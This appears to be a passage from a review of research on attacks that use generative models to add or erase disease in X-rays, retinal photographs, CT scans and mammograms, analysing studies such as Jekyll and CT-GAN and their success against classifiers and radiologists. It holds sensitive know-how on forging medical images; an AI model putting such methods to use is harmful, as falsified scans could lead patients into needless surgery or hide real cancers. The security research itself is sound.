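Xia, Chartsias and Tsaftaris (2020), in *Pseudo-healthy synthesis with pathology disentanglement and adversarial learning*, describe this trade-off in models that remove disease from brain scans. Some earlier models preserved identity by penalising any difference between input and output. A heavy penalty may prevent the model from changing the scan enough to remove a large stroke or tumour, but if the penalty is too light, the result may no longer look like the same patient. A heavy penalty does less harm when the disease causes slight, widespread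 changes, as Alzheimer's does.

Mangaokar and colleagues also varied the severity of the injected disease, so that images from successive visits could imitate its natural progression.

### When a translation model invents disease by accident

A translation model can add or erase a disease even when its developers want neither. The adversarial loss trains the model to produce images that resemble the target collection. If tumours are more common in that collection than in the input images, adding tumours makes the outputs resemble it more closely.

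Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) tested this on simulated brain MRI in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*. Their models converted FLAIR images into T1 images, two types of MRI that show the same tissue with different contrast. A correct conversion would leave every tumour in place and add none. They trained several models, varying the share of target images with tumours from 0% to 100%, then converted 300 new images, 53% of which had tumours. Instead of a doctor, they used a classifier that was 80% accurate on real images.

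The study compared three kinds of training across 33 models. CycleGAN changed the diagnosis most, and the classifier found more tumours in its converted images when its target collection contained more of them. A GAN trained on matched pairs of FLAIR and T1 images changed the diagnosis less, but its pixel errors still varied with the share of tumours in the training data. The third kind had no discriminator and only minimised the pixel difference from the correct T1 image. It was the least biased, but it failed on tumours if its training data contained none.

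The discriminator's training data explains the CycleGAN result. If every real T1 image in training shows a healthy brain, the discriminator can treat a tumour as a reliable sign that an image came from the generator. The generator can then lower its loss by erasing the tumour. Jekyll deliberately uses the same effect to add disease, with a target collection of only diseased images.

Cohen and colleagues advised against giving such translated images to doctors for diagnosis, though they did not object to using them to train other models. A similar concern appears in *Hallucinations in medical devices* (Granstedt, Kc and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration. The paper defines a hallucination as an error that looks plausible, and its list of causes includes training losses that match a model's output to a target collection. It shows a CT image that software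 had sharpened from reduced data, in which two loops of bowel and some plaque-like spots were false. A radiologist can usually recognise an ordinary fault, such as streaks across a scan, but Granstedt and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to find every hallucinated feature without a reference image.

In a translation attack, the attacker creates the same difficulty on purpose by removing the original that would serve as the reference. If a hospital uses generative software to convert or sharpen its scans, a lesion that the patient doesn't have is not proof of an attack, because the software may have hallucinated it.

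### Information hidden in a translated image

Cycle consistency assumes that a generator can restore the original only if the translated image visibly preserves it. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) showed in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* that this assumption can fail. They trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 street maps. One photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The roof was plain grey in the translated map, but the return translation restored the dots almost perfectly.

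A map leaves out most of what a photograph shows, so many different photographs fit the same map. The cycle loss still penalises every missing detail, and the model learned to store the details as faint variations in the map's pixels. Chu and colleagues made these variations visible by boosting the contrast, then added random noise to the maps. Noise of about 3 levels on the 256-level scale, too faint to notice, changed the restored photograph almost as much as stronger noise did. Ordinary JPEG compression also ruined the restoration. Smoother noise, which varied gradually from pixel to pixel, did little damage, so the information had to be in the fine differences between neighbouring pixels.

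*Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs* (Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko, 2019) reports the same behaviour in two other translation models. It also includes an example in which a CycleGAN converted street scenes from a video game into maps of labelled objects. The model labelled a car as part building and part tree, yet the return translation restored the car perfectly. A translation can therefore be badly wrong and still have a low cycle loss.

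Medical translation can lead a model to hide information for similar reasons. Xia and colleagues point out that removing a lesion from a brain scan leaves no visible trace of where it was, so the model must either hide the location in the image or invent one when it restores the lesion. In their example from a stroke patient, CycleGAN restored a lesion with a different shape in a different place. Their own model stores the lesion's outline in a separate map, so the healthy-looking image doesn't have to contain it. Adding a disease can also lose information. For example, fluid around the lungs covers anatomy that $F$ must later redraw.

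Hidden information strengthens the case for a separate identity loss. In the worked example, the other patient's image had a cycle loss of 0.60 because $F$ could not recover the victim's image from it. If faint pixel changes in that image stored the victim's anatomy, the cycle loss could drop to almost zero. Without an identity loss, the other patient's image would then have a lower total loss (0.05) than the victim's image with an enlarged heart (0.42). With an identity loss, the victim's image would have the lower total, at 0.57 compared with 0.95.

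Training pushes $F$ to restore the original from the altered image, so an investigator who obtained the attacker's $F$ might recover much of the patient's real X-ray, provided nobody had compressed the altered file. No one appears to have tried this with a medical attack.

### Could the classifier respond to something the doctor can't see?

The signal that Chu and colleagues found carries information to the return generator, and there is no particular reason for it to affect a diagnostic classifier. But they also noticed that the cycle loss has the same form as an adversarial attack, since it trains one network to produce inputs that make another network give a chosen output. Jekyll's disease loss also has this form, with a disease classifier as the second network.

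A fourth row in the worked example could be the victim's healthy X-ray with an added invisible pattern that makes the classifier 95% sure of disease. The adversarial loss might stay at 0.05, the disease loss would fall to 0.05, and the identity and cycle losses might be 0.01 each. The total of 0.12 is far lower than the 0.57 for a visibly enlarged heart, so the formula by itself favours an adversarial perturbation over a convincing disease. The discriminator might learn to recognise the pattern and penalise it, but Bashkirova and colleagues argue that discriminators are poorly placed to detect hidden signals because they are never given a real and a generated version of the same scene.

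With everyday photographs, edits that fool one classifier often fail on others. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) tested a method that edits a picture until a classifier changes its answer. The edits succeeded against the classifier that guided them, but for most guiding classifiers, independent classifiers put well under half of the edited pictures in the intended category. The figure was around 70% for the only guiding classifier with robust training. *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* (2021) found that common quality measures may rate a tiny adversarial change above a realistic one that has to alter more pixels.

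A translated medical image may fool a classifier partly through signals that doctors don't see. If so, a high success rate against classifiers would overstate how convincing the disease looks to doctors.

Mangaokar and colleagues sensibly tested Jekyll's images on a second disease classifier, trained on different patients from the first. But the two classifiers share a network design, and for retinal photographs both started from a network trained on ImageNet. Bortsova and colleagues found that perturbations carried over best from one classifier to another under these conditions. The second classifier's agreement is therefore weaker evidence for the retinal photographs than for the X-rays, where perturbations carried over less well. For cardiomegaly, there is also some evidence that visible changes accounted for much of the effect on the classifiers. A heatmap tool from another research group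 highlighted the heart in both real and translated X-rays, and doctors who read the translated X-rays usually reported the disease.

A classifier can also respond to things that a doctor sees but rightly ignores. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained GANs to make COVID-negative X-rays resemble positive ones. The GANs made the lungs cloudier, as a radiologist would expect, but they also changed the image borders and frequently added or removed written annotations and the markers that label left and right. Their classifiers reliably classified the translated X-rays as positive. Swapping only the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray shifted the predicted odds of COVID-19.

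In one of DeGrave and colleagues' two datasets, the positive X-rays came from scientific publications and websites and the negative ones from a single US hospital, so the markers differed in style between the two groups. Such an extreme mismatch is less likely in Jekyll, because its healthy and diseased X-rays came from one collection. Subtler differences are still possible, since DeGrave and colleagues found that classifiers also learned shortcuts from their second dataset, where all the X-rays came from the same region of Spain.

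## How often did translated X-rays and retinal photographs mislead classifiers and doctors?

When Mangaokar and colleagues tested Jekyll, a disease classifier labeled 83% to 100% of the translated images with the intended disease, depending on the disease. Three hospital doctors saw an enlarged heart in most of the translated X-rays and could not tell translated X-rays from real ones. These results all come from one paper, presented at an IEEE security symposium in 2020. No one appears to have repeated the experiments since, and parts of the experimental design probably make the attack look easier than it would be in a hospital.

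### How the researchers tested Jekyll

Mangaokar and colleagues gave the attacker X-rays from 24,000 of the 30,805 patients in the US National Institutes of Health collection and kept those from the other 6,805 for testing, so no patient appeared in both sets. The retinal photographs, also split by patient, came from EyePACS, a platform for retinopathy screening. The Jekyll paper describes this collection as 88,702 patients with two photographs each, but *An interpretable multiple-instance approach for the detection of referable diabetic retinopathy* gives 88,702 as the number of photographs, which would mean about half as many patients. The second paper also cites an estimate that a quarter of the photographs are too blurred or badly exposed to grade, so some of the disease labels may be unreliable.

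The attack and the test used separate disease classifiers and patient-recognition networks. The attacker's pair supplied the disease and identity losses for training Jekyll, and the test pair measured the results. The disease injection rate is the share of translated images that the test classifier labeled as showing the disease. The identity preservation rate is the share that the test recognition network matched to the right patient.

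| Disease added | Images translated | Disease injection | Identity preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | 6,235 | 82.8% | 95.2% |
| Pleural effusion | 6,883 | 95.7% | 94.4% |
| Severe diabetic retinopathy | 680 | 99.6% | 97.5% |
| Proliferative diabetic retinopathy | 703 | 100% | 88.4% |

An attack succeeds only if the same image passes both tests. The paper doesn't report how often that happened, but the pass rates for the two tests set limits on it. For cardiomegaly, between 78.0% (82.8 + 95.2 − 100) and 82.8% of the images passed both. For effusion, the range is 90.1% to 94.4%. For proliferative retinopathy, the figure is exactly 88.4%, because every image passed the disease test.

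The researchers translated only images that the classifier had correctly labelled healthy and the recognition network had matched to the right patient, so any change in these results had to come from the translation. This selection doesn't inflate the injection rate, because it excludes healthy images that the classifier had already labelled diseased. It may slightly inflate the identity rate, because it leaves out patients who are hard to recognise.

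### Where the translations failed

Mangaokar and colleagues inspected some of the failed images by eye. In some failed cardiomegaly images, the heart was larger than before, but apparently not large enough for the classifier. In others, the original X-ray had no distinct heart outline for Jekyll to enlarge. The failed effusion images showed some fluid beside one or both lungs, but too little for the classifier to detect. A doctor might still have reported disease in some of these images, and a hospital that used a lower cut-off might have counted them as positive.

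Mangaokar and colleagues suspect that identity failures had a different cause, with the added disease covering or disrupting the anatomy that made the patient recognisable. Fluid can hide large areas of the lungs and ribs, and the pale "cotton wool" spots that Jekyll added to retinas can obscure the blood vessels. This fits the retinal results, where identity preservation was 97.5% for severe retinopathy but 88.4% for the more advanced proliferative stage.

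### How much the classifier results can show

The test classifiers were not very accurate. On balanced sets of real images, they were right 80% of the time for cardiomegaly, 80.7% for effusion, 87.1% for proliferative retinopathy and 90.4% for severe retinopathy. Mangaokar and colleagues do not report separately how many real cases each classifier caught.

The classifier may have detected effusion more reliably in translated X-rays than in real ones. It reported effusion in 95.7% of the translated X-rays, but its overall accuracy was 80.7%. To catch 95.7% of real effusions at that accuracy, it would have had to raise a false alarm on about 34% of X-rays without effusion. If its false alarm rate was lower, it caught a smaller share of real effusions than of translated ones. Jekyll may have added unusually obvious disease, or it may have learned patterns that this type of network in particular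 responds to, since the attack and test classifiers share a design (DenseNet-121) and learned from the same image collection. A classifier with a different design, trained at another hospital, would have been a better test, but Mangaokar and colleagues did not try one, nor did they test any commercial product.

The identity results have a similar weakness. The recognition network matched every image to a patient on a fixed list, with no option for "none of these". An image that differed somewhat from the victim's anatomy would still count as a match if it resembled the victim more than it resembled any other patient on the list.

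For X-rays, the researchers trained the network on patients who had at least ten images each, and it recognised 96.6% of real test images. For retinas, they had only two photographs per patient, one of each eye, so they added blurred and rotated copies to reach 14 images per patient. The retinal network's 99.9% accuracy therefore probably shows that it could recognise copies of photographs it was trained on. An eye clinic would have a harder task because it would compare the altered photograph with one from an earlier visit, taken at a different angle and in different light.

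Mangaokar and colleagues also used software to trace the blood vessels in each photograph before and after translation, then scored the similarity of the two tracings, with 1 meaning identical. The average was 0.89 for severe retinopathy and 0.71 for proliferative retinopathy. They attribute the lower score to proliferative disease making vessels swell and leak. It is hard to judge whether 0.71 would satisfy an ophthalmologist, because the paper gives no score for two real photographs of the same eye.

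### Which parts of Jekyll mattered

To see what each loss contributed, Mangaokar and colleagues retrained Jekyll without the disease loss, without the identity loss, and without either. They also fitted two other translation models, StarGAN and IPCGAN, into the Jekyll framework and tested a third, Pix2Pix, as a baseline. Each cell below gives the disease injection rate and then the identity preservation rate, as percentages.

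| Version | Cardiomegaly | Pleural effusion | Proliferative retinopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Jekyll | 82.8 / 95.2 | 95.7 / 94.4 | 100 / 88.4 |
| No identity loss | 75.7 / 86.7 | 97.5 / 91.4 | 99.8 / 82.2 |
| No disease loss | 49.4 / 94.6 | 55.2 / 97.1 | 89.3 / 93.8 |
| Neither (plain CycleGAN) | 45.2 / 94.2 | 44.2 / 96.9 | 96.7 / 85.0 |
| StarGAN | 74.6 / 79.8 | 70.0 / 90.8 | 87.9 / 93.1 |
| IPCGAN | 36.1 / 99.3 | 64.3 / 99.3 | 2.4 / 98.5 |
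| Pix2Pix | 62.2 / 0.3 | 97.6 / 0.08 | 100 / 0.1 |

Plain CycleGAN injected cardiomegaly in only 45.2% of cases. It kept the patient recognisable in 94.2%, though this is easier when the image hardly changes. Adding the disease loss raised injection to 75.7% but cut identity preservation to 86.7%. Adding the identity loss as well raised both, injection to 82.8% and identity preservation to 95.2%. The researchers also saw noise and blurring in images from the version without the identity loss, so that loss seems to have improved image quality as well as protecting the patient's anatomy.

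On retinal photographs, by contrast, even plain CycleGAN injected proliferative retinopathy in 96.7% of cases. This may be because advanced retinopathy leaves conspicuous spots, so a generator that merely copied a healthy retina would do badly against the discriminator. It is harder to explain why adding only the identity loss to CycleGAN lowered retinal injection from 96.7% to 89.3% but raised effusion injection from 44.2% to 55.2%. The paper gives only one result per version, so differences of a few points may just be variation between training runs.

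StarGAN came closest to Jekyll in overall performance and preserved identity better than Jekyll on the retinal photographs. It uses one generator and one discriminator, while Jekyll uses two of each.

IPCGAN was designed to make faces look older while keeping the person recognisable. It preserved identity almost perfectly but added retinopathy to only 2.4% of the photographs, so most of its outputs were probably close to copies of the originals. When the researchers gave the disease more weight, image quality fell.

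Pix2Pix had the opposite problem. It produced convincing disease, but the recognition network matched almost none of its images to the victim. Pix2Pix needs matched pairs of healthy and diseased images, and since none existed, the researchers paired images at random. On disease injection alone, Pix2Pix was slightly better than Jekyll on effusion and equal to it on retinopathy, which shows why the identity test is needed.

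### Making the disease progress

If the patient returns for another scan, the attacker needs the disease to progress believably. For retinopathy, Mangaokar and colleagues trained separate models for the severe and proliferative stages. The X-ray labels do not indicate how severe cardiomegaly is, so the researchers blended each healthy X-ray with its translated version in different proportions to imitate intermediate stages. The test classifier's estimated probability of cardiomegaly rose steadily as the translated share increased. One doctor from their reader study looked at several examples and considered the stages plausible.

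However, all the stages in a series came from the same original X-ray. At a real follow-up visit, the hospital would take a new X-ray, with the patient positioned and breathing a little differently. The attacker would have to translate the new X-ray separately and give it a heart that matched the earlier forgery, which Mangaokar and colleagues did not test.

### What doctors saw in the translated X-rays

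The reader study covered only cardiomegaly because the researchers had difficulty recruiting retinal specialists. The three readers, none of them radiologists, worked at different hospitals and had experience with chest X-rays. Two were resident physicians in internal medicine, and the third was a senior resident in general medicine.

Each doctor read 150 X-rays: 50 real ones without disease, 50 real ones with cardiomegaly, and 50 that Jekyll had translated to show cardiomegaly. Nobody told them that some were fake. For each X-ray they chose "disease", "no disease" or "other", with no time limit. The researchers discarded five "other" answers out of 450.

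At least two of the three doctors reported cardiomegaly in 80% of the translated X-rays and 88% of the real cases. All three reported it in 60% of each group. These votes imply that an individual doctor reported it in about 79% of the translated X-rays and 82% of the real cases, a more useful comparison for a hospital where one doctor reads the image. The doctors reported it in about 8% of the real X-rays without disease, according to the error rates in the paper's appendix, so Jekyll's changes were clearly visible to them.

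Mangaokar and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between 80% for the translated X-rays and 88% for the real ones (p = 0.41), but with only 50 images in each group, they could easily have missed a true difference. A standard 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 6 points higher for the translated X-rays to about 22 points higher for the real ones.

The paper also appears to misprint one doctor's accuracy on the 100 real X-rays. It lists the three doctors' scores as 91.9%, 86.6% and 91.8%, which average 90.1%, but gives their average as 86.8%. The third score seems to be wrong, because the appendix lists that doctor as giving false positives on 4.0% of the X-rays and false negatives on 14.2%. Those rates would make the doctor's accuracy 81.8% and the average 86.8%. The doctors' votes on the real cases also fit the lower figure.

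Three features of the study limit what the 80% can show:

- **The images were strong examples.** The researchers used only diseased X-rays, real or translated, to which the test classifier gave a probability above 0.8. That makes the comparison between the two groups fair, but the 80% does not apply to all of Jekyll's output. An attacker with one victim has to work with whatever that victim's X-ray produces.
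- **The researchers retouched the translated X-rays.** Real X-rays in the collection often have text in a corner, and Jekyll blurred it. The researchers sharpened the text so that the doctors would concentrate on the anatomy. Without this step, the blurred text might have given some of the fakes away.
- **The doctors saw each X-ray alone.** They had no earlier image of the same patient to compare it with, so the study did not test whether Jekyll's identity preservation would convince a person.

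### Could doctors tell which X-rays were fake?

In a second task, the same doctors judged whether each of 100 X-rays with cardiomegaly was real or computer-generated. Half were real and half came from Jekyll. The doctors' accuracies were 48%, 48% and 55%. The average was 50.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. Taking the majority answer lowered accuracy to 47%, and the doctors agreed with one another barely more than they would have by chance.

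The doctors had a strong tendency to trust the images, which the average does not show. If "positive" in the appendix means "fake", which seems the likelier reading, they caught only about 17% of the fakes and wrongly called 16% of the real X-rays fake. They therefore accepted about five out of six X-rays as real in both groups, even though they knew some might be fake. Radiologists might do better, especially if they could see the images at full size.

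### What later studies add

Jekyll's images are only 256 by 256 pixels. That is enough to show the outline of a heart, but a doctor viewing one at a hospital workstation would probably notice the lack of detail. Mangaokar and colleagues suggested that a different network design could produce larger images. *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (Afaq and Raza, 2026) describes an X-ray editor, built for research rather than attack, that works at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, or 16 times as many pixels. In a test of 2,400 requests to add or remove one of six findings, including cardiomegaly and effusion, 93.5% of the edits made the requested change without altering other findings or spoiling the image. Two readers who did not know which method had produced each image accepted 93.3% of a sample of 240, but they knew what change to look for, which makes this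 an easier test than an unprompted diagnosis.

In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) built an editor to study the mistakes of X-ray classifiers. They asked one radiologist and one radiology resident to assess 400 edited X-rays each, without telling them which finding the editor had tried to add. The two readers considered 93% of the images realistic. They saw cardiomegaly in 92% of the images meant to show it, and effusion in 93% of the images meant to show effusion. The study included no real X-rays for comparison, which Cooke and colleagues acknowledge may have made the results optimistic. The readers also saw cardiomegaly in at least 35% of the images meant to show each of the other findings, so the 92% figure overstates how precisely the editor followed the request.

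Cooke and colleagues also ran edited X-rays through four classifiers, including two recent foundation models (large models trained for many tasks), ElixrB and Ark+. Adding one finding tended to raise the predicted probability of the others. Both foundation models tended to predict pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs) whatever the editor had added. Cooke and colleagues conclude that the classifiers use one disease as a shortcut for predicting another, although some of the effect may come from extra findings the editor introduced. In a translation attack, this could produce a report listing diseases the attacker never intended to add. The study measured shifts in probability rather than yes-or-no answers, so its results can't be compared directly with Jekyll's injection rates.

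Two other groups added cardiomegaly to X-rays with StyleGAN, a GAN known for realistic images. In *Towards disease-aware image editing of chest X-rays*, Saboo, Dierkes and colleagues (2021) edited real X-rays of healthy patients as a proof of concept. *CheXplaining in Style* (2022) describes a way to explain a classifier by finding edits that change its answer. Two versions of the search found such an edit for 95% and 96% of images for cardiomegaly, and for 91% and 94% for effusion. Those rates apply only to the classifier that the method was explaining, so they do not show whether the edits would mislead a different one. The diffusion attack by Pal and colleagues tried to change the classifier's answer without changing the doctor's reading, so it is not a replication of Jekyll either.

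For retinal photographs, *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* (Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues, 2025) reports the kind of expert study that Jekyll lacked. The researchers used a diffusion model to add or remove signs of diabetic retinopathy, aiming to train doctors and educate patients. Six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers tried to pick the one edited photograph from sets of three. They succeeded 36.3% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. In a second test, five ophthalmologists graded photographs as healthy or as diseased enough to need referral. They were right on 81% of the real photographs and gave the intended answer on 78% of the edited ones. But for this test the researchers had chosen edited photographs that more than five participants had mistaken for real in the first, and the images were only 224 by 224 pixels.

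Participants in the first test spotted photographs edited to look healthy more easily than those edited to look diseased. Ilanchezian and colleagues suggest that the model smoothed the image as it erased the lesions and sometimes left traces of them. Mangaokar and colleagues did not measure how well Jekyll removes disease.

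## What happened when CT scans and mammograms were altered?

When Mirsky and colleagues added lung cancer to CT scans, three radiologists who did not know about the tampering diagnosed cancer 99% of the time. When real cancers were removed, they found no cancer at least 90% of the time. Two studies of altered mammograms had more mixed results. In one, the alterations made radiologists worse at judging who had cancer, but the radiologists could easily identify the altered images at the higher of two resolutions. In the other, a classifier misclassified 69% of the altered images, and radiologists recognised between 29% and 71% of the altered images as fake.

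### How CT-GAN changes a small part of a large scan

A CT scan is a stack of cross-sections called slices. A scan with 600 slices of 512 by 512 points has about 157 million voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels. Mirsky and colleagues estimated that the best GANs of the time could handle about 2 million pixels, so they gave their own GAN only a small piece of the scan.

The software cuts out a block around the chosen spot, rescales it to a cube of 32 voxels on each side, and blanks out a cube of 16 voxels on each side in the middle. The generator fills in the blank, guided by the surrounding tissue. The software then returns the block to its original proportions and puts it back in the scan. The generator handles 32,768 voxels instead of the scan's 157 million, and creates only an eighth of them.

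The researchers trained two GANs of the same design. They trained one only on cubes containing large lung nodules (round growths) at least 10 mm across, so it fills any blank with a large nodule. They trained the other only on cubes with harmless nodules under 3 mm, so it fills the blank with benign-looking tissue. The discriminator receives the surrounding tissue as well as the centre, so it can penalise a nodule that doesn't connect properly to nearby airways and vessels.

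Mirsky and colleagues chose inpainting because CycleGAN had failed on 3D scans, possibly for lack of training data. Labelled collections had at most a few hundred scans, and the one they used had only 169 nodules of the right size before they added rotated and shifted copies. They also argue that filling a gap is easier than translating between different people's bodies, and that the filled piece blends into the scan without a visible border.

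CycleGAN can work in 3D if the task is small enough. For *M3Dsynth*, Zingarini, Cozzolino and colleagues (2023) adapted a 3D CycleGAN to fill in the blanked centre of a cube taken from a CT scan. They used it, CT-GAN's network and a diffusion model to make 8,577 altered samples. They usually enlarged a small nodule or shrank a large one, because this was less conspicuous than creating or erasing one. A nodule classifier gave the enlarged nodules scores similar to those of unaltered malignant nodules, and the shrunken nodules scores similar to those of unaltered benign ones. The researchers pointed the classifier at the altered spot, so the test does not show whether software searching a whole scan would have found the nodule.

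### Eighty scans read without a warning

For CT-GAN's main trial, Mirsky and colleagues prepared 80 complete lung scans. They injected cancer into 30, removed it from another 30, and left 20 untouched, half with real cancer and half without. Each injected scan had one to four added nodules, averaging 14.4 mm across. In the removal scans, the researchers erased every nodule.

Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, spent about ten minutes on each scan. They did not know the purpose of the study. A lung cancer screening model that had won the 2017 Data Science Bowl also read the scans.

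On the untouched scans, the radiologists found cancer in 29 of 30 readings of patients who had it and in none of the 30 readings of patients who did not. On the injected scans, they diagnosed cancer in 89 of 90 readings, and the model did so in all 30 of its readings. The paper's overall figure of 99.2% combines both results.

The radiologists agreed that a third of the patients whose scans had injected cancers needed immediate surgery or a biopsy, and that all of these patients needed follow-up. The injected cancers seemed more malignant to the more experienced radiologists.

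The paper gives inconsistent figures for removal. The text reports a success rate of 94% against the radiologists and 100% against the model, but the detailed results table has different numbers:

| Source of the removal figure | Radiologists | Screening model | All four averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 94% | 100% | 95.8% |
| Results table, by patient | 90% (81 of 90) | 87% (26 of 30) | 89.2% |
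| Results table, by nodule | 95% (174 of 183) | 93% (57 of 61) | 94.7% |

In the table, the third radiologist and the model each found cancer in four of the removal patients, but the text gives the exact figures you would get if each had found it in none. Removal worked most of the time by either set of figures. The paper claims that the model misdiagnosed every tampered patient, but in the table this is true only of injections.

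Some removals failed because the repair looked abnormal. In one case, leftover noise resembled "ground-glass" cancer, which appears as a hazy patch. One radiologist mentioned noise in the area of one removal, but nobody reported anything else odd about the scans. Mirsky and colleagues suggest that the radiologists were concentrating so hard on finding nodules that they overlooked other clues, an effect known as inattentional blindness.

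In some ways, the attack was easier in the trial than it would be in a hospital. All the scans came from a public collection of 1,018 scans of 1,010 patients, so almost no patient had an earlier scan for comparison. CT-GAN was also trained on scans from this collection, so the results do not show how well it would work on scans from elsewhere.

Mirsky and colleagues argue that more radiologists would probably not have changed the results, because the three in the study agreed closely with one another (a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement). Their argument is reasonable for large, obvious nodules like these, but three people are too few to show how much radiologists vary, especially on subtler alterations.

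### Twenty scans read after a warning

The researchers then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans, five of each kind. This time the radiologists had to say which cancers were real, which were fake and where a cancer had been erased.

After the warning, injections still misled the three readers in 60% of readings (9 of 15, across five patients) and removals in 87% (13 of 15). Even with so few readings, the fall from 99% to 60% for injections is large enough to take seriously, but the small fall for removals could easily be chance. The paper also gives success rates of 70% and 90%, which include the attacks' 100% success against the model. Those rates are less useful for judging the warning, since a warning can't affect the model.

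Removals were especially hard to locate. The radiologists correctly identified only 2 of the 30 removed cancers they assessed, and they wrongly suspected a removal in 5 of 23 unaltered places. Their average accuracy was 39% for removals and 61% for injections. One radiologist noticed a recurring pattern that exposed several of the fakes, which suggests that education could help. But the radiologists had little confidence in their answers, and Mirsky and colleagues think a doctor who expects to be wrong might not report a suspicion.

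Nancy Boniel, one of the radiologists, told the Washington Post, "I was quite shocked." The newspaper's report, *Hospital viruses* (Zetter, 2019), also quotes Christian Dameff, an emergency physician and security researcher, who points out that doctors take several further steps before they operate or start chemotherapy. A biopsy of an injected tumour, for example, should find no cancer. Dameff adds that the patient would still be distressed by a possible cancer diagnosis and might have trouble with insurance. These checks help much less when an attacker removes a tumour from a scan, because a patient whose scan looks clear may never have a biopsy.

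### Would a pasted tumour have worked as well?

An attacker doesn't need a GAN if they can copy a tumour from one scan into another. To test this, Mirsky and colleagues cut ten nodules out of their scans, removed the background tissue and used software to paste them into healthy scans. They mixed the altered scans with ten scans of real cancer and asked the radiologist with five years of experience to find the fakes.

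The radiologist identified all ten fake scans but also called three of the ten real ones fake. The pasted nodules cut across airways, had visible edges and did not match the grain of the surrounding image. Each CT scanner produces its own noise pattern, so a piece of one scan can look out of place in another.

Mirsky and colleagues contrast this with CT-GAN's near-perfect success, but CT-GAN achieved that against radiologists who didn't know any scans were fake. This radiologist was looking for fakes, so the fairer comparison is with CT-GAN's 60% success rate after the warning. The radiologist was also the one who had noticed the telltale pattern in CT-GAN's images. The result still favours inpainting over pasting, though by less than Mirsky and colleagues imply.

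### How a newer screening model responded

The screening model in the CT-GAN trial dates from 2017. In *Auditing Sybil*, Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2026) studied a newer one, which estimates a person's risk of lung cancer over the next six years from a single CT scan. To find out what the model relies on, they added and removed nodules using diffusion-based inpainting.

Their nodule removals were convincing, at least in isolation. Two radiologists looked at 40 small cubes of lung tissue without seeing the whole scans. Half the cubes showed real healthy tissue, and the other half had a nodule removed. The radiologists got 57% right, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing, and they tended to answer "real".

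Sybil's response to an added nodule depended on its position. The researchers tried the same malignant nodule in more than 5,000 positions in one patient's scan. It raised the risk score sharply in some positions and had no effect in at least one. Across about 200,000 insertions in 12 scans, Sybil responded less to malignant nodules near the outer edge of the lung. Removing a nodule did not always lower the score, because for many patients with confirmed cancer, Sybil based its score mostly on the rest of the scan. In one healthy patient, half the predicted risk came from heart-monitor electrodes on the skin.

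An attacker therefore couldn't rely on the 100% injection rate that CT-GAN achieved against the older model. This is hardly a defence, because the weaknesses that would make Sybil miss an injected cancer also make it miss real ones.

### Mammograms translated with CycleGAN

In *Injecting and removing malignant features in mammography with CycleGAN*, Becker, Jendele and colleagues (2018) translated whole mammograms rather than small regions. They trained CycleGAN on 680 images from 334 women, about half with suspicious masses, to convert images with masses into images without them and vice versa.

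The model learned the broad differences first, changing brightness and contrast early in training. It then added or removed glandular tissue, and later it thickened the skin, which can be a sign of cancer. It started adding and removing lumps only after that. It tended to build new lumps on something already in the image, such as an island of breast tissue or a harmless calcium deposit. The researchers thought the added lumps looked somewhat more realistic than the areas where lumps had been removed. Ilanchezian and colleagues found a similar difference in retinal photographs.

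Three radiologists rated each image for the likelihood of cancer and judged whether it had been altered. They read 60 images at 256 by 256 pixels. Becker and colleagues then trained the model on images with about three times as many pixels, and the radiologists read another 72 images. Each cell below lists the three radiologists' AUCs, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The first two columns list the radiologists in the same order, and the last column lists their AUCs from lowest to highest.

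| Image size | Finding cancer in original images | Finding cancer in altered images | Telling altered from original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 × 256 | 0.85, 0.75, 0.67 | 0.63, 0.77, 0.69 | 0.48, 0.50, 0.66 |
| 512 × 408 | 0.78, 0.77, 0.84 | 0.69, 0.59, 0.60 | 0.92, 0.92, 0.97 |

At the lower resolution, the alterations had a clear effect on only one radiologist, and that result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). This radiologist was also the only one who could spot altered images better than chance. At the higher resolution, all three radiologists became worse at finding cancer but could tell which images were altered.

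The researchers scored the altered images against the patient's true diagnosis, so if CycleGAN had removed a real cancer, the correct answer was still "cancer". A radiologist with an AUC of 0.84 on the originals would drop to about 0.16, well below the 0.5 expected from random guessing, if every alteration reversed the diagnosis perfectly. The lowest score was 0.59, so the alterations made the radiologists less accurate without reversing their judgement overall.

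A faint checkerboard-like grid was the main sign that the larger images were fake. This is a known fault in GANs, caused by the way the network enlarges a small internal version of the image to full size. Becker and colleagues attribute the grid's greater visibility in larger images to their finer textures and to the small amount of training data. They had expected longer training to make the fakes easier to spot, but the radiologists identified images from earlier and later in training about equally well.

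The resolution changed between the two readings, but so did what the radiologists knew. By the second, they knew the first reading's results, which model the researchers had used, and roughly what faults to expect. That knowledge probably explains some of their improvement in spotting altered images. A test with fresh readers at both resolutions would have separated the two effects.

Becker and colleagues concluded that the threat was not yet imminent. Mammograms in clinical use have about a hundred times as many pixels as the study's test images, and neither of its models produced images close to that size.

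### Larger mammograms and a classifier

In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) made altered mammograms of up to 1,728 by 1,408 pixels, about 12 times as many pixels as in Becker's larger images. Their dataset contained 4,346 mammograms from 1,284 women at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, 366 of whom had biopsy-proven cancer.

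The researchers trained one GAN to insert cancer and another to remove it. Unlike CycleGAN, these GANs were not trained by translating the altered image back. Instead, the training penalised any difference between the altered image and the original, because a tumour takes up little of the breast and most of the image should stay the same.

The researchers also built a diagnostic classifier that had an AUC of 0.82 on real images. They then altered the test images and counted how many of the classifier's correct answers became wrong.

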